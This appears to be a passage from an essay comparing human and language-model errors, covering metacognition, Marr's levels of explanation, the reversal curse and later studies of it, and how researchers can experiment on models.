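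Their example for grounding is a transcript that contains the threat "say that again and see what happens". They argue that a model might treat this as a neutral remark because it can't hear the speaker's voice or see how close the speaker is standing. But a person reading the transcript can't hear or see the speaker either. A fair test would give both the transcript or both a recording. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do have some evidence that models are worse at this. They cite a review that found models' detection of irony and sarcasm often unreliable.

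Their example for parsing is a program that splits "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". They say that no person would make an error like this at the same stage, because people perceive a situation while a tokenizer only cuts up a string. This compares the first step in a model with a much later one in a person. The cells at the back of the eye, where a person's visual processing starts, don't recognise what they detect either. A model's later layers combine tokens, so an awkward split doesn't have to lead to a misunderstanding, though it can make some tasks harder, such as counting letters.

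### People as they are and people at their best

The philosopher Cameron Buckner warned in 2013 against what he calls "anthropofabulation". Millière and Rathkopf explain this as defining a mental ability in human terms and exaggerating how well people perform, so that a machine fails to meet a standard that people don't meet either.

Parts of the seven-stage comparison have this problem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is slow and biased, and say contact with the world and other people helps to correct it. But their table describes people who reason about causes, monitor their uncertainty and hold back when they aren't sure. Yet Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers misidentified the cause of their own choices, and John Dean was confident about conversations that never took place. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves describe how people judge a statement by how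 fluent and confident it sounds, and cite a mock trial in which jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible.

They make their strongest claim about metacognition, which they say models lack "entirely". In their view, a model that writes "I'm not sure" is only producing words, with no internal signal of confidence behind them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests this. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton measured models' confidence in their answers, then let the models decline to answer. When the researchers altered the models' internal states to strengthen the signals of confidence, the models declined less often. They declined more often when the signals were weakened.

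This contradicts the claim that models have no such signals, though it doesn't show that the signals are accurate. A model has to produce some token, but it can produce "I don't know", so it is also misleading to say that a model must always answer.

Other evidence counts against the idea that nothing inside a model separates truth from falsehood. Orgad, Gekhman and their colleagues could often use a model's internal state to pick out the right answer even when the model usually gave a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, whose earlier theory Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite in support, conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

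The random walk is a reasonable description of sampling but too general to explain particular errors. Robert Long makes this point on Experience Machines about calling a model "just" a next-token predictor. That description fits both GPT-2 and GPT-5, so it can't explain why one writes chaotic English and the other is a competent programmer. It also can't explain why they make different mistakes.

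The differences in grounding, motivation and value remain even when people are described realistically. A text-only model has never burned its hand on a stove, and it doesn't lose its job when it gives bad advice. These differences probably explain some errors, but they are less relevant to others, such as forgetting to carry a digit in addition, which doesn't depend on having a body or a career.

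### How different is a different mechanism?

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr made "mechanism" more precise by distinguishing three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The first is what the system computes and why. The second is the algorithm, meaning the steps the system follows and how it represents the information. The third is the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

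One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which adds prices because a shopper has to pay the total. If a register and a child both fail to carry a digit, they may have made the same mistake at the level of the algorithm, even though their mechanisms differ.

People and language models always differ physically. If that were enough to make their errors different in kind, experiments would be unnecessary. Millière and Rathkopf object to definitions based on physical differences because such definitions make it logically impossible for a silicon computer to share any human ability. They recommend comparing algorithms rather than hardware.

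At the level of the algorithm, the answer varies by case. It can differ even for the same model and sum, depending on whether the model gives the result immediately or writes out its working.

Two systems can also share the cause of an error without sharing an algorithm. VanLehn's pupils learned to borrow from the leftmost column because every early example fitted both that rule and the correct one. Any learner that generalised from those examples, including a language model, could have made the same mistake. The problem and the information available to the learner explain the mistake, which places the explanation at Marr's first level. It would be odd to call such a similarity "only external", since a teacher could prevent the error in every kind of learner by adding a three-column subtraction problem to the examples.

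Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model isn't really competent if it solves a problem in a different way from people. They argue that a model can add if it has learned a general method that works for new sums, even if no person uses that method. A model that only looks up memorised sums can't add in this sense, because it fails on any sum it hasn't memorised.

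One objection is that human thought is the right standard, because people are the only undisputed example of a system that thinks in language, and models learned from people's text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point. Researchers have to begin by looking for abilities they recognise, but they shouldn't assume that every genuine ability must work as it does in people.

This is a good reply to someone who dismisses a model's successes because of how it achieves them, but it is weaker against the claim about errors. A model can be fully competent at addition and still reach the wrong answer 85 by a route that no person would take. Defenders of the "only external" view can therefore accept that models are competent and still hold that their mistakes are different from people's.

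### What a pattern of errors can show

Much of what psychologists know about the mind comes from behaviour, although the word "external" suggests that behaviour reveals little about what happens inside. Fromkin used slips like "a kice ream cone" to work out the order in which speakers prepare a phrase. Long says on Experience Machines that cognitive psychologists have long learned how a system works by studying where it breaks down.

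Long uses this to criticise both sides of a familiar argument about whether models can be conscious. One side says they can't be, because they make things up, contradict themselves and misreport their own thoughts. The other replies that people do all of this too. Long thinks neither point settles anything. A system can be confused and still be intelligent or conscious, so a model's errors don't rule out either. But the fact that everyone makes errors doesn't show that people and models make the same ones, or make them for the same reasons. To argue well, either side has to start from a specific pattern of errors and explain what it suggests.

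His example of such a pattern is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". They invented facts about imaginary celebrities, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and trained GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each. For some facts the name always came first, and for others the description always did.

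When the description had come first in training, the largest GPT-3 model could supply the name 96.7% of the time. When the researchers gave it the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For facts that had put the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. (Descriptions are harder to reproduce word for word, which partly explains the 50%.)

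The researchers also checked whether the model had the right name available but didn't produce it. For facts stated with the name first, they gave the model the description and measured the probability of the correct name, which was no higher than for a random name from the same set. The error was therefore not a slip. Models could also reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so it wasn't a general failure of logic either.

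The pattern suggests that the model stores a fact in one direction, like a printed phone book, where it is easy to find a number from a name but hard to find a name from a number, even though the information is the same. Training gives a reason to expect this. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on a sentence of the form "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A, but doesn't directly reward it for predicting A after B. Berglund and colleagues also cite experiments in which changing a stored fact in one direction did not change it in the other.

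They found a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained the model to avoid giving information about private individuals.

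People have some trouble with reversal too. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and psychologists have found that backward recall is generally harder. Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as extreme as the one they found in language models, but they didn't test people on the same facts.

### What became of the reversal curse

Later experiments narrowed the conclusion. The training objective matters a great deal. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of ordinary text because so many facts are rare. They improved results by also training models on reversed text that kept names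 intact.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on next-token prediction can sometimes reverse a fact even when its training text doesn't include the reverse, which some researchers had concluded was impossible. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, they added sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to facts like "Alice's husband is Bob". A model with about a billion weights then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

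They also proved a result for a very simple model with one layer. When someone asks for Bob's wife, let

$$h = \text{score of "Alice"} - \text{score of another wife's name}$$

If the training data includes only the husbands, $h$ is exactly zero, so Alice is no more likely than any other wife. If it also includes the identity sentences, $h$ is above zero for every other name. Many sets of weights fit the training sentences, and training tends towards the smallest set by a certain measure. With the identity sentences included, the smallest set also links Bob back to Alice. The proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites, which helps it considerably.

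So the error depends on what the model learned from and how, and this kind of system can avoid it. But a model that no longer makes the error may still not store each fact as a single link that works in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of a sentence. One model correctly answered 86.4% of the reversed questions about the imaginary celebrities, and another answered 45.0%. When the training never required the models to fill in the name that came first in the sentence, they could not answer the reversed questions.

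They then compared the models' internal states for a fact and for its reverse. The two remained far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't find a consistent step that led from one to the other. The models seem to have stored the fact and its reverse separately, as if a publisher had added a second section to the phone book, sorted by number. The classifier could detect only simple relationships, so it may have missed a more complicated link. The experiment also used small models.

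Correct answers in both directions would have hidden this. A tester who saw only the 86.4% might have concluded that the model now understood the fact as a person does. But we don't know whether people store a fact once or twice, so storing it as two separate entries may not make the model different from people.

Models that reason before they answer complicate the comparison further. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. The paper compares this to a person who recalls a name on the tip of their tongue after more effort. Thinking may help because a model can list likely candidates and check each one in the direction it can recall, much as someone with a phone number could find its owner by reading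 through the phone book.

Long was right that the reversal curse suggests a different way of storing knowledge, at least for models with ordinary training that answer without reasoning first. The later results don't refute this, but they show that a small change in training or more reasoning before answering can remove much of the difference in behaviour.

### What researchers can do to a model but not to a person

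Researchers can test explanations of a model's errors far more freely than explanations of a person's. They can copy a model, change one number inside the copy, and give both the same question. They can also retrain a model without one kind of sentence, as Coda-Forno and colleagues did when they stopped hiding the first name. They can't repeat a child's schooling to find out which lesson caused a subtraction bug.

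Researchers can briefly disrupt part of a person's brain with magnetic pulses, and surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain directly while a patient is awake. Brain injuries also show which abilities can fail separately. But all of these affect many neurons at once, and a person who has answered a question will remember it when asked it again.

Claims that models and people use different mechanisms rest on more direct evidence about models than about people. For addition, researchers have traced what happens inside a model, but they infer what people do from what schools teach, the pattern of people's errors and people's accounts of their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson gave good reasons to distrust such accounts. Millière and Rathkopf warn that evidence about models can mislead too, because researchers can find a readable pattern inside a model that contributes little to its behaviour, and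 may see human-like processes where there are none.

This freedom can also help psychologists. *Language Models as Models of Language* suggests that controlled experiments on models could test ideas about how people learn language. For example, if a model learns a grammar rule from about as many words as a child hears, that is evidence against a theory that says no learner could do so. But researchers would still need experiments on children to find out whether they learn the rule in the same way.
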